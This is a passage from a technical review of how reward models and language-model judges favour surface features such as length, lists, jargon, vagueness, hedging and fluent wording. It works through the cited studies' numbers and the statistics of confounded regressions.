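They chose 100 questions for each feature. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena. For sycophancy, they generated questions that express an opinion, such as one asking whether modern art is just lazy. For vagueness, they used questions about research on language technology, where a reader should want specifics. GPT-4o answered each question, rewrote the answer to have more of the feature, and then rewrote it again to have less. The two rewrites form the pair.

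Four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters scored the pairs. All four were trained on the Skywork collection of 80,000 preference pairs. Three chatbots (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) also judged the pairs. For each pair, three people chose one version or declared a tie, and the majority decided. They were crowdworkers in the United States and the United Kingdom, except for vagueness, where three of the researchers judged the pairs. The human judgments of vagueness therefore come from people who already suspected that the vague answers were worse.

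The study uses two measures. Skew is the share of pairs in which a model prefers the version with more of the feature. Miscalibration is the share of pairs in which the model's choice differs from the human majority's. A model can match people's skew and still make different choices. For example, if a model prefers the longer version in pairs 1 to 6 of ten, and most people prefer it in pairs 5 to 10, both have a skew of 60%, but they disagree on eight pairs, so miscalibration is 80%.

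The table gives the results for the reward models. The upper limit for length follows from the other entries and the average miscalibration, which was 39.4%.

| Feature | Reward models' skew | People's skew | Miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | about the same | 12.6% |
| Vagueness | about 61% | much lower | over 50% |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | at most 44% |
| Sycophancy | slightly below people's | about 50% | 40.6% |
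| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | over 50% |

The reward models favored structure most, but people preferred the structured versions about as often, so there is little bias relative to human preference. The reward models chose the version with jargon slightly less than half the time, but still far more often than people did. For length, they chose the longer version in 60% of 100 pairs, which is barely distinguishable from no preference given a margin of error of about ten points. This result suggests a bias only because people chose the longer version in about a third of pairs.

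The reward models preferred the sycophantic version about as often as people did, but the chatbots acting as judges preferred it in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs. An audit of one kind of grader can therefore be misleading about another, even on the same pairs.

Part of the miscalibration comes from disagreement among the annotators. Bharadwaj and colleagues report an agreement rate that counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3, so the lowest possible value is 66.7%. For length the rate is 71.9%, so only about 16% of the votes were unanimous, less than the 25% expected if all three annotators had chosen at random. Many of the majority votes on length could easily have gone the other way with three different annotators, and even an excellent reward model would fail to match a good share of them. For vagueness, the rate is 85.7%, and about 57% of the votes were unanimous.

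Rewriting also adds noise. RATE's errors cancel in an average of score differences, but skew is the share of differences that are positive, and a leftover error can change the sign of a single difference. Suppose a feature adds exactly 0.1 points to every response, and the leftover differences between the two rewrites average zero with a standard deviation of 0.5. The average score difference is still 0.1, but the skew is only 58%, compared with 100% if the edits were perfect. An auditor who reports skew should therefore also report the average margin.

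Some edits also consistently changed a second feature. In the paper's example for vagueness, the specific answer is in prose, while the vague one is a long bulleted list with a label for each point. The reward models chose the structured version in 89.5% of the pairs made to test structure. If many of the vague answers look like this example, part of the apparent preference for vagueness is a preference for lists.

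### Training labels and retraining

Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked for the same preferences in 2,500 of the reward models' training pairs. When only one response was structured, it was labelled as preferred 65.5% of the time, compared with 54.4% when only one contained jargon. A reward model could have learned both preferences from these labels.

The training labels don't explain the reward model's preference for length as easily. On the edited pairs, the correlation between the length difference and the choice was −0.09 for people and 0.67 for the reward model. In the training labels, the correlation was also close to −0.09. Averaged over the five features, the correlations on the edited pairs were −0.12 for people and 0.36 for the reward model. Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that reward models may amplify weak patterns in their training data.

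The comparison is fairer than one between different datasets, because the people and the reward model judged the same pairs. But inconsistent human votes pull a correlation towards zero, and the votes on length were very inconsistent. The training labels may also be biased towards length in a way that a simple correlation misses. For example, if longer responses in the data were more often wrong, the labels could be biased towards the longer of two equally correct answers and still show no overall correlation with length.

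To reduce the biases, the researchers trained the reward models further on edited pairs. They selected training pairs in which neither response had the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected response, and kept the label. They made between 500 and 1,000 such pairs per feature. For structure and jargon, they also added ordinary chat examples. The table shows the changes in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

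| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

Skew fell for all five features, but the reward models clearly moved closer to people only on vagueness and jargon. If every changed choice on length went from the longer version to the shorter one, about 9 of every 100 pairs moved into agreement with the majority and 6 moved out of it. The corresponding numbers for vagueness are 26 and 4. The figures in the earlier table imply that people preferred the shorter version in at most 58% of the pairs where the reward models preferred the longer one, so switching a random selection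 of those choices to the shorter version would have worked about as well.

The design of the new pairs probably explains much of this. In all of them, the feature appears only in the losing response, so a reward model can fit them by penalising the feature everywhere. This helps if people nearly always dislike the feature, but the model overcorrects if they like it in some answers, as with lists. Teaching the model to ignore a feature would also require pairs in which the better response has it.

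Retraining on the combined pairs for length, jargon and vagueness lowered the average RewardBench score by only about 0.9%. It reduced the skew for length to 45.2%, still above the human figure of 33.7%, and the skew for jargon to about 23%, close to the human figure of 20.9%.

### Explanations tested in both directions

All of these tests start with a feature that someone already suspected. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a language model to propose the features. The language model is given a prompt, two responses and which one the reward model scored higher, and it suggests reasons for the higher score, such as "directly answers the question before providing additional context".

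Each suggestion then has to pass two tests. Another language model adds the property to the lower-scoring response, which should raise its score, and removes it from the higher-scoring response, which should lower its score. To keep the edits small, this model first receives short phrases that mark where the property appears. He and colleagues use the results as training data, so the explainer learns to prefer suggestions that pass both tests.

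Each test compares an original with a single rewrite, but requiring a suggested property to pass both the addition and removal tests gives some protection against rewriting errors. Suppose every rewrite gains 0.3 points from better polish, and the property itself has no effect on the score. The score rises by 0.3 whether the rewriter adds or removes the property, so the property passes the addition test but fails the removal test, which requires the score to fall. However, a property with a real effect of 0.2 points also fails, because removing it changes the score by −0.2 + 0.3 = +0.1.

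Requiring both tests doesn't help when adding a property also improves the content. In one example, the user asks why cattle can fly. The lower-scoring response confusingly describes cattle as having "wings or the ability to fly" but not being naturally capable of flight. To make it answer directly, the rewriter put "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start, and the score rose from 0.3 to 3.0. The score may have risen because the answer came first or because the response now contained a clear, correct answer. In the opposite test, the rewriter moved a correct answer from the beginning to the end, and the score fell from 7.1 to 5.8. This smaller change is better evidence about position because the answer stayed the same.

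Across three reward models, the trained explainers' suggestions passed both tests 38% to 48% of the time, compared with 35% to 38% for GPT-4o's suggestions. Any change in the right direction counts, however small, so a suggestion whose edits moved the score at random would pass both tests 25% of the time. If all wrong suggestions passed at that rate and all correct ones passed, 36% to 54% of the trained explainers' passing suggestions would be wrong. Repeating each edit several times and requiring a minimum change would make the tests stricter.

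To search for biases, He and colleagues took 50 pairs scored by one reward model. They kept suggestions that passed both tests and came from pairs where the reward model disagreed with the human label. GPT-5.5 then grouped and filtered these into six suspected biases:

- padding that repeats the answer;
- polished, prestigious wording;
- restating the user's own details;
- covering neighbouring topics that nobody asked about;
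- stronger, more decisive wording;
- precise statements of uncertainty.

The paper illustrates polished wording by changing "You can expect around 70% accuracy" to "You may anticipate an accuracy level of approximately 70%". Polished wording and decisive wording are both relevant to fluency bias.

The list is a good source of hypotheses, but the procedure doesn't establish that all six are biases. A useful property can also occur in a pair where the reward model disagrees with a person, and GPT-5.5 made the final decision about which properties are unrelated to quality. No human judged the edited versions, so there is no equivalent of the human skew in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. The example for statements of uncertainty also changes the content by adding a claim of 80–90% confidence that the prompt doesn't support.

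He et al. also retrained the reward models on edited pairs. They added a suspected bias to rejected responses, had GPT-4o check that the chosen response was still better, and mixed the results with ordinary preference pairs. As a control, which Bharadwaj et al. did not report, they trained the same reward models on an equal number of ordinary pairs alone. On RewardHackBench, a test of resistance to superficial tricks, one reward model's accuracy rose from 70.2% to 77.8% with the edited pairs and to 74.8% with ordinary pairs alone. Across the three reward models, ordinary pairs alone produced roughly 60% to 70% of the gain on this benchmark. The edited pairs mattered more on a second test, JudgeBiasBench, where the same reward model's accuracy rose from 62.6% to 70.4% with them and to only 65.1% without them.

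## Measuring a preference for fluent text

Unlike length, which can be measured by counting words, fluency has no agreed unit. Wording can be smooth, confident or familiar, and a text can have one of these properties without the others. A standard legal disclaimer is familiar but rarely confident, and a confident answer may be full of spelling mistakes. An auditor therefore has to pick a measurable proxy, and the regression can only detect a preference for what that proxy measures.

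### Errors, ratings and tone

Counting grammar and spelling mistakes is the most objective way to measure fluency, but chatbots make few of them. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had crowdworkers check 900 texts, most of them by chatbots, and the workers found mistakes in about 1%. At that rate, too few response pairs differ in their number of mistakes for a regression to estimate a useful coefficient. The count also doesn't distinguish a clumsy but correct sentence from a graceful one.

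Human fluency ratings come closer to what readers perceive, but raters find it hard to judge one quality separately from the rest. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues included some answers that belonged to a different prompt. Workers marked more factual errors in these answers, even though being off topic doesn't make an answer less true. A fluency rating could likewise reflect an overall opinion of the answer, as GPT-4's feature labels for HH-RLHF may have.

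Language models are cheaper raters with a similar weakness. Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, had GPT-4 rate news summaries on four qualities, including fluency. When GPT-4 gave all four ratings in one reply, its scores for coherence and factual consistency correlated at 0.98, compared with 0.32 for human experts. On the rating scale that worked best overall, GPT-4 agreed with the experts less about fluency (a rank correlation of 0.37) than about the other three qualities (0.43 to 0.46).

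Confident tone is easier to vary, because an auditor can add or remove a phrase such as "I'm not sure". But tone also carries information. If a doctor says "I think" only when she is unsure, her patients are right to trust those statements less. Preferring confident wording is a bias only to the extent that the confidence is a poor guide to accuracy.

### Perplexity and cross-entropy

The usual automatic measure is the probability that a language model assigns to the text. A language model reads a response one token at a time and gives each token a probability based on the prompt and everything before it. For a response y with T tokens on prompt x,

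perplexity = exp( −(1/T) Σ log P(y_t | x, y_<t) ),

where y_t is the token at position t and y_<t stands for the tokens before it. Suppose a response has four tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Their product is 1/64, their geometric mean is 0.35, and the perplexity is 1/0.35, or 2.8. The model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens at each step. Lower perplexity means more predictable text.

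Perplexities from different language models are hard to compare because the models divide text into tokens differently. If a second model also gives the whole response a probability of 1/64 but splits it into six tokens, its perplexity is only 2.0. Per-byte cross-entropy avoids this problem by dividing by the size of the text in bytes, the units in which a computer stores it (one per character in most English text):

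cross-entropy per byte = −(1/bytes(y)) Σ log P(y_t | x, y_<t).

If the response takes up 20 bytes, both models get log(64)/20, or 0.21.

Some researchers have treated predictability as fluency. *Exploring Question-Specific Rewards for Generating Deep Questions* (2020) describes training a question-writing network with negative perplexity as its fluency reward. But perplexity matches human opinion only moderately. *Unified Detoxifying and Debiasing in Language Generation via Inference-time Adaptive Optimization* (2022) reports a correlation of 0.41 between perplexity and human ratings of sentences, so perplexity accounted for about 17% of the variation in the ratings. *Role-Aware Artificial Intelligence Across Augmentation and Automation in Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2026) also notes that human writing tends to have higher perplexity than a language model's output. Few readers would call all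 human writing less fluent.

One reason for the mismatch is that content affects perplexity. An answer with an unusual surname or an exact figure is harder to predict than a vague one, however smoothly it reads. If a reward model gives higher scores to low-perplexity answers, it may be rewarding smooth prose or penalising specifics. The relationship between perplexity and quality is also nonlinear. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites earlier evidence that quality falls at both ends of the likelihood range. For instance, a sentence repeated over and over becomes very easy to predict, but it isn't good prose. If both extremes lower the score, a single linear coefficient could still be near zero, so it's worth adding a squared term.

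Perplexity also depends on how the auditor presents the text to the language model. According to *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), placing a dataset's answer directly after the question can produce an artificially high perplexity. The paper's method first collects the model's natural response to the question, then places the answer in a response of that style and computes perplexity over the answer alone.

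### Assertive wording and factual errors

The French arena votes don't show whether people reward fluent text. Hosking and colleagues partly answered this question for confident wording. In their first experiment, one group of crowdworkers marked ten kinds of error in each text, and another group rated its overall quality from 1 to 5. When the researchers regressed the quality ratings on the errors, refusing a reasonable request lowered the rating most, while factual errors had a much smaller weight.

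The workers may have cared about factual errors but failed to notice them, so the second experiment tested whether tone makes errors harder to spot. Five chatbots wrote 1,500 outputs, including summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. They had hidden instructions to sound cautious or authoritative, or to use simple or complex language. Crowdworkers marked the errors, and the researchers checked 300 of the outputs. The table shows the share of outputs with a factual error, excluding refusals.

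| Instruction to the chatbot | Marked by crowdworkers | Marked by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Authoritative and assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The crowdworkers marked errors in cautious outputs about three times as often as in assertive ones, but the researchers found twice as many errors in the assertive outputs. The complexity of the outputs hardly changed how often the crowdworkers marked errors.

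The researchers' own percentages come from small samples, about 14 errors in 57 assertive outputs and 6 in 48 cautious ones, and the 95% interval for the difference includes zero. The researchers also knew the hypothesis. But even if the two kinds of output were equally accurate, the crowdworkers would have been wrong to see three times as many errors in the cautious ones.

Assertiveness, as rated by a third group of workers, had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality, and complexity had a correlation of 0.53. Hosking and colleagues point out that the causal direction is unclear, since readers may perceive a good answer as more assertive. Besides changing the tone, asking for caution raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24% and tended to make the outputs shorter. When a user asked how to make sloe gin, one chatbot told to be cautious described how to make ordinary gin and suggested looking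 elsewhere for a recipe. A reader had good reasons apart from tone to give that answer a low rating. The experiment is therefore better evidence that assertive wording hides errors than that people prefer such wording when the content is the same.

If people overlook errors in assertive answers, their choices will teach a reward model to score such answers too high. The researchers found a possible sign of this. At the same rated quality, Llama 2 13B sounded more assertive than Command 52B. Meta trained Llama 2 by reinforcement learning with a reward model, while Cohere trained Command on preference scores without that step. The researchers call this evidence preliminary because the two chatbots also differ in other ways.

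### Hedged answers in five reward models

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, ICML 2026) directly tested how five reward models respond to confident wording. Three are from the Skywork family, one is from the Allen Institute for AI, and one is an older OpenAssistant model based on the DeBERTa network. The questions came from four collections with known answers: GSM8K-MC (school mathematics), MMLU (academic subjects), PlausibleQA (general knowledge) and BigBench (mixed tasks).

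For each question, the researchers compared the score of a correct answer with that of an incorrect one. They then changed "The answer is …" to "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is …" in the correct answer only. This lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. (The paper's text gives 22.6%, but its results for each model are in points and average to the same number.) So in at least 22.6% of the pairs, on average, the hedge lowered the correct answer's score by more than its original lead over the incorrect answer.

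The table shows how often the hedged correct answer still scored higher than the direct incorrect one, and the average loss of accuracy in percentage points.

| Reward model | GSM8K-MC | MMLU | PlausibleQA | BigBench | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 32.0% | 46.0% | 40.1% | 42.3% | 9.4 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 25.4% | 30.9% | 24.4% | 31.7% | 30.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 47.1% | 55.6% | 62.8% | 46.7% | 23.1 |
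| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 35.1% | 56.8% | 77.7% | 38.6% | 22.6 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 26.5% | 46.3% | 66.8% | 43.0% | 27.1 |

On the mathematics questions, all five models scored the direct wrong answer above the hedged correct one more often than not.

A small penalty for hedging a correct answer is reasonable, because hedging makes the reply less useful. Fein and colleagues propose that a reward model able to do the task should rank a direct correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, then a hedged wrong one, and a direct wrong one last. By this standard, hedging a wrong answer should raise its score. On GSM8K-MC, the four newer models scored the hedged wrong answer higher than the direct one in only 0.7% to 5.6% of cases.

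The preference for direct wording also depended little on whether the reward model could identify the right answer. On MMLU, Skywork-Llama-8B preferred the direct version of the correct answer for 99.7% of the questions it got right and 98.6% of those it got wrong. The one clear exception was AllenAI-Llama-8B on PlausibleQA, where the figures were 84.6% and 23.5%, so it usually favoured the hedged version on questions it got wrong.

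In a related test, the researchers added a label of low, medium or high confidence to each correct answer and recorded which label the reward model scored highest. A well-calibrated model would give "high" the top score mainly on questions it could answer. The correlation between the top-scoring label and the model's success on the question was 0.35 for the best model and almost zero for DeBERTa.

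These edits are cleaner than those in the human experiment because they leave the answer unchanged. But the main test used a single hedging phrase and very short answers, and no people judged the same pairs. Annotators in HH-RLHF and PRISM also tended to reject responses that expressed uncertainty, so the reward models may be reproducing a human preference. The test shows that the reward models depart from the proposed ranking, but not whether they penalise hedging more than people do.

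### Familiarity to one language model

In another experiment, Fein and colleagues asked whether reward models favour the writing style of particular language models. They started from the negative of per-byte cross-entropy, so that higher values mean more predictable text. For a language model m, this is

s_m(y | x) = (1/bytes(y)) Σ log P_m(y_t | x, y_<t).

A high value could mean that the response is in the style of model m, or just that it is easy for any language model to predict. To separate the two, the researchers computed the same quantity for a panel of other language models and subtracted the panel's median:

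Δs_m(x, y) = s_m(y | x) − median of s_p(y | x) over the other models p.

Here are two made-up answers:

| | s_m | Panel median | Δs_m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer in common words | −0.20 | −0.22 | +0.02 |
| Answer with many rare names | −0.50 | −0.47 | −0.03 |

Model m gives the two answers very different values, mainly because rare names are hard for every model to predict. The subtraction removes this shared difference and shows that the first answer is slightly more predictable to model m than to the panel, and the second slightly less.

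The subtraction also removes most of what a reader would call fluency. If every model predicts a smooth, conventional answer well, the answer's Δs_m is close to zero for every model. A reward model could strongly favour such answers even if its scores showed no correlation with Δs_m. The experiment therefore measures a preference for text that is unusually familiar to one model, which Fein and colleagues call model-style sensitivity.

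The experiment could miss even a general preference for chatbot prose, because all ten of its language models had been through post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave the same human-written openings to models with and without post-training and kept continuations of similar length. Pangram, a program for detecting AI text, flagged 98.5% of the continuations by post-trained models and 9.2% of the others. Post-trained models evidently share a recognisable style, so subtracting a panel of them removes much of that style from the measure.

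The reward models scored 4,800 responses by 24 language models, two for each of 2,400 prompts. Each reward model has ten rank correlations between reward and Δs_m, one for each of ten language models. The average absolute correlation for each reward model was between 0.08 and 0.12. The correlations are mostly weak, but they are real, since sampling error alone would give an average of about 0.01.

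Some individual correlations were larger, at about 0.2 to 0.4 in absolute value. The correlation for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was positive for all five reward models and ranged from 0.18 to 0.37. For Llama-2-7B, it was −0.21 for one reward model and +0.16 for another. A correlation of 0.1 accounts for roughly 1% of the variation in reward rankings, and one of 0.37 accounts for roughly 14%.

Skywork-Qwen-8B is based on Qwen3-8B, but its rewards correlated only 0.06 with familiarity to that model, compared with 0.24 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The reward models therefore do not simply prefer text that is familiar to the language model they were built from. Perhaps Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is relatively good at predicting better answers. The correlations don't control for quality or for which language model wrote each response, so they can't rule this out.

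They also pool responses to different prompts, which can be as misleading here as it was for length. An auditor could avoid this by regressing the reward margin on the within-pair difference in Δs_m, along with correctness and a term for each author. Adding the panel median as a separate feature would also give a coefficient for general predictability, which the subtraction discards.

### Predictable text and language-model judges

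Much of the other evidence on familiar wording concerns language models used as judges. Their biases may differ from those of reward models, as they did for sycophantic answers.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, grouped response pairs from Chatbot Arena by their difference in perplexity, as measured by the judge. In each group, they compared how often the judge and the human voters chose response A. Four of six judges favoured the lower-perplexity response more strongly than people did, and so did several Llama models in a further test. The preference of those four judges changed little when they had written one of the responses. The researchers concluded that judges favour their own writing because it is predictable to them. As with the edited pairs, though, part of the gap between judges and people could come from noise in the human votes.

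Stureborg and colleagues compared GPT-4's ratings of 1,600 summaries with experts' ratings and measured perplexity with GPT-3. Summaries that GPT-4 rated 2 out of 5 for coherence had an average perplexity of 8.15, and those it rated 5 had an average of 5.34. For the experts, the averages were 6.80 and 6.36. GPT-4 may have used the top rating more sparingly, which would exaggerate this contrast. GPT-4 also gave higher ratings to summaries of more predictable articles, but the experts' ratings had no such relationship. This second result is harder to explain by how sparingly GPT-4 used the top rating.

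*Who Judges Matters* (2026) uses a regression much like the one in a reward model audit. Judges tended to support responses from their own model family, even with controls for quality, style and length. Adding the response's likelihood under the judge reduced the coefficient for shared family by 61%, though it remained significant. Likelihood itself had a clearly positive coefficient (0.144). *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compares outputs with similarly low perplexity and finds that judges still favoured their own, clearly on a coding test (a ratio of 1.48, where 1 means no preference) but barely on health questions (1.03). Familiar wording seems to explain part of judges' self-preference, though less than Wataoka and colleagues suggested.

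Post-training may not be the main source of this preference. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* reports that post-training makes a model's own writing more predictable but barely changes its preference for predictable writing when it acts as a judge. Many reward models start from the same kind of network and could inherit this preference, but confirming that requires testing reward models themselves.

### Tests with the content held fixed

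Few studies hold the content of an answer fixed, vary how smoothly it reads, and compare a reward model's choices with people's. *reWordBench* (2025) comes fairly close. It applies 28 changes, such as paraphrases and typos, to the inputs of reward models and measures how much less often they rank the better response first. The models lost accuracy even with natural changes, so wording affects the ranking, but the loss doesn't show which wording the models prefer. Some changes may also alter the content. One converts the text to speech and back, and *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) cautions that changes of this type may not fully preserve meaning.

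A more direct test would have a language model write up the same list of claims twice, once smoothly and once awkwardly, at about the same length. Readers would first confirm that both versions make the same claims with the same certainty. Other readers would then choose between the versions, as people did when Bharadwaj and colleagues tested jargon and vagueness. If the reward model picked the smooth version in 90% of pairs and people picked it in 65%, the gap would be evidence of fluency bias relative to human preference.

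The same test could include pairs in which the smooth version contains an error and the awkward one doesn't. Ordinary votes are a poor standard for those pairs because readers may overlook errors in confident prose. The auditor would need answers checked by experts, and could then measure how often the reward model prefers the smooth version despite its error.

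## When a feature and quality cannot be separated

In unedited response pairs, the longer answer is often the better one, so an auditor without a good measure of quality can find a length effect even in a reward model that scores only quality. The error grows with the correlation between length and quality.

### The length coefficient with quality left out

Suppose the reward margin depends on two feature differences, one in length and one in quality:

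margin = b_L × length + b_Q × quality.

The auditor measures only length. Least squares with a single feature divides the covariance of length and margin by the variance of length. Putting the formula for the margin into that ratio gives

estimated length coefficient = b_L + b_Q × cov(length, quality) / var(length).

The second term is called omitted-variable bias, where "bias" means an error in the estimate, not a fault in the reward model. When both differences are standardised, the covariance divided by the variance equals their correlation ρ, so the auditor's estimate is b_L + b_Q × ρ. The examples below use b_Q = 1.

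If the reward model ignores length (b_L = 0) and the correlation is 0.5, the audit reports a length effect of 0.5. Eight pairs show how this happens. Response A is one standard deviation longer than B in four pairs and one standard deviation shorter in the other four. When A is longer, it is better by one standard deviation in three pairs and worse by the same amount in one. When A is shorter, these counts are reversed. The margin equals the quality difference, so it averages (1 + 1 + 1 − 1) / 4 = 0.5 when A is longer and −0.5 when A is shorter.

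The error can also hide a real effect. With b_L = 0.5 and a correlation of −0.5, the estimate is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, and the audit misses a reward model that favours length. An auditor could get such a correlation from the hard pairs in RM-Bench, where the wrong answer is often the longer one. Collecting more pairs doesn't help in either case, because the confidence interval narrows around the wrong number.

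### A noisy measure of quality

The obvious solution is to add a quality rating to the regression, but ratings contain errors. Their reliability, λ, is the share of their variation that reflects true quality. If the errors are random, the part of the false length effect that remains is

b_Q × ρ × (1 − λ) / (1 − λρ²).

With a correlation of 0.5 and a reliability of 0.6, the remaining false effect is 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.85, or about 0.24. The rating removes only about half of the false effect. Length still predicts the part of quality that the rating missed, so the regression still gives length some weight. In the second example, where the true length effect is 0.5, the same rating raises the estimate from zero to only 0.26.

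Averaging several ratings improves reliability. If four raters each have a reliability of 0.6 and make independent errors, their average has a reliability of 0.86, and the false effect falls to 0.09.

Raters who favour long answers cause a different problem. Suppose their rating equals true quality plus 0.3 times length, with no random error. True quality is then the rating minus 0.3 times length, so a reward model that scores only quality gets a length coefficient of −0.3. The auditor would wrongly conclude that it penalises long answers. This is a particular risk when a language model supplies the ratings.

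### Correlations close to one

Even with a perfect quality measure, a high correlation ρ between length and quality makes the length coefficient imprecise. Its variance is proportional to 1 / (1 − ρ²), which is 1.3 at a correlation of 0.5 and 10.3 at 0.95. At 0.95, a thousand pairs give about as precise an estimate as a hundred pairs in which length and quality are uncorrelated.

Such data still give a good estimate of the sum of the two coefficients. Compared with uncorrelated features, a correlation of 0.95 halves the variance of the estimate of b_L + b_Q but makes the variance of the estimate of b_L − b_Q twenty times as large. The auditor knows how much the reward model favours answers that are both longer and better, but not how much of this preference is due to length and how much to quality.

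In some real datasets, length and quality are even harder to separate. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,530 pairwise judgments from practising attorneys on 30 legal tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 had written the outputs, using different prompts for three intended levels of quality. In 99.3% of the human comparisons, the longer output was also the one intended to be better. The attorneys chose the intended better output about 67% of the time, less often than if they had always chosen the longer one. Because the longer output was almost always the intended better one, these judgments can't show how much of the attorneys' preference was for length. Yang and colleagues also had outputs judged again with the lengths inverted. But changing the length of a legal document usually changes its content too, and they caution that this test "does not identify length bias separately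 from substantive quality".

If two features always vary together, no number of pairs can separate their coefficients, because any two coefficients with the right sum fit equally well. Ridge regression splits the sum evenly between the two features if they are standardised.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) give an example in *OSCAR* with judges that may favour chatbots from their own model family. Two chatbots from different families are compared by one judge from each family, and both judges pick each chatbot half the time. The chatbots could be equally good and the judges fair, or the first chatbot could be better by 1 on the log-odds scale, with the first judge underrating its own family by 1 and the second overrating its own by 1. Both explanations predict the same votes. A fair judge from a third family would distinguish them, because it would choose the first chatbot 50% of the time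 under the first explanation and 73% under the second.

With many features, checking the correlation of each pair of features is not enough. Total words, words in lists and words in prose may have only moderate correlations, but any two of them determine the third. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, derive a measure that detects this. For a Bradley-Terry model built from features, it is the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of the feature differences, after scaling by how the features vary in the responses that matter for the application. This eigenvalue measures how much the pairs vary along the combination of features that varies least. For two standardised features, it is proportional to 1 − ρ. The bound on the estimation error is inversely proportional to this eigenvalue, and becomes infinite when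 one feature is an exact combination of others.

The same problem affects reward model training. Pukdee and colleagues trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested them on UltraFeedback, a general collection of instructions. Models trained on the two datasets with the least useful variation by this measure, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, reached accuracies of 74.0% and 74.8%. Models trained on the other two reached 78.4% and 82.2%. Four datasets are too few to isolate the cause, especially since HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF concentrate on safety and the best result came from training on UltraFeedback itself.

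### Estimating quality from the same choices

Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* that an auditor without quality ratings cannot separate quality from length bias by estimating both from the choices, however many comparisons the auditor collects. The result applies to a regression that gives every response its own strength, to represent quality, and adds length as a feature, with its coefficient representing bias.

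Suppose a long answer beats a short one with log-odds of 0.5. The long answer may have a quality of 0 and a length bonus of 1, while the short answer has a quality of 0.5 and no bonus. Or the long answer may have a quality of 1 and the short answer 0.5, with no length bonus for either. In general, if an analyst lowers the length coefficient by any amount and raises each response's quality by that amount times its length, every predicted choice stays the same.

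Xu and colleagues confirmed this on 48 sets of real judgments by language models. They fixed the length coefficient at different values and refitted everything else, and the fit was identical to four decimal places. Using 26 times as many comparisons made no difference.

Software may still report a single answer if the analyst has given the coefficients a prior distribution that favours values near zero. With a weak prior on the length coefficient, the reported value is approximately

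cov(apparent quality, length) / var(length),

where apparent quality is true quality plus the length bonus. This equals the true length coefficient plus the covariance of true quality and length divided by the variance of length. It is the omitted-variable formula again, so the correction assumes that quality and length are uncorrelated.

The correction assumes that quality and length are unrelated, and it works when that is true. Xu and colleagues built answers from true and false statements, added empty elaboration to some answers independently of their accuracy, and asked judges to find the best five of 30. With Llama-3.1-8B as the judge, the correction raised the share of the best five found from 50% to 82%. The benefit shrank as quality and length became more correlated, and the correction began to do harm at a correlation between 0.22 and 0.60, depending on the setup. It also lowered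 the share found by a simulated judge with no bias from 86% to 79%.

A model can estimate the length coefficient when the same content is written at two lengths and both versions share a quality parameter. Edited pairs rely on this principle. The chatbot terms in the French arena study are also not perfectly confounded with length, because each chatbot wrote answers of many lengths.

### Subtracting the human coefficient

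The same algebra shows how much of the confounding cancels when an auditor compares a reward model with people on the same pairs. Let r_L and r_Q be the reward model's weights on length and quality, and h_L and h_Q the corresponding human weights on the same scale. If neither regression measures quality, the difference between the two length coefficients is

(r_L − h_L) + ρ × (r_Q − h_Q).

The first term is the difference the auditor wants to measure. The second is zero only if the reward model and people give quality the same weight, or if length and quality are uncorrelated. The table uses a correlation of 0.5 and human weights of 0.2 for length and 1.0 for quality, so the human length coefficient is 0.7.

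| Reward model | Length weight | Quality weight | Length coefficient | Apparent excess over people | True excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same weight on quality | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Less weight on quality | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.3 |
| More weight on quality | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0 |

The second reward model favours length as much as the first, but it seems almost free of excess length bias because it tracks quality poorly. If training made it recognise quality as well as people do without changing its length weight, the apparent excess would grow from 0.05 to 0.3. An auditor who watched only this number would think the model had become worse. The third model gives length the same weight as people do, but it seems biased because it tracks quality better.

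Adding a noisy quality rating to both regressions reduces the error but does not remove it. If the rating's reliability is 0.6, the multiplier on the difference in quality weights falls from 0.5 to 0.24, and the second model's apparent excess rises to 0.18.

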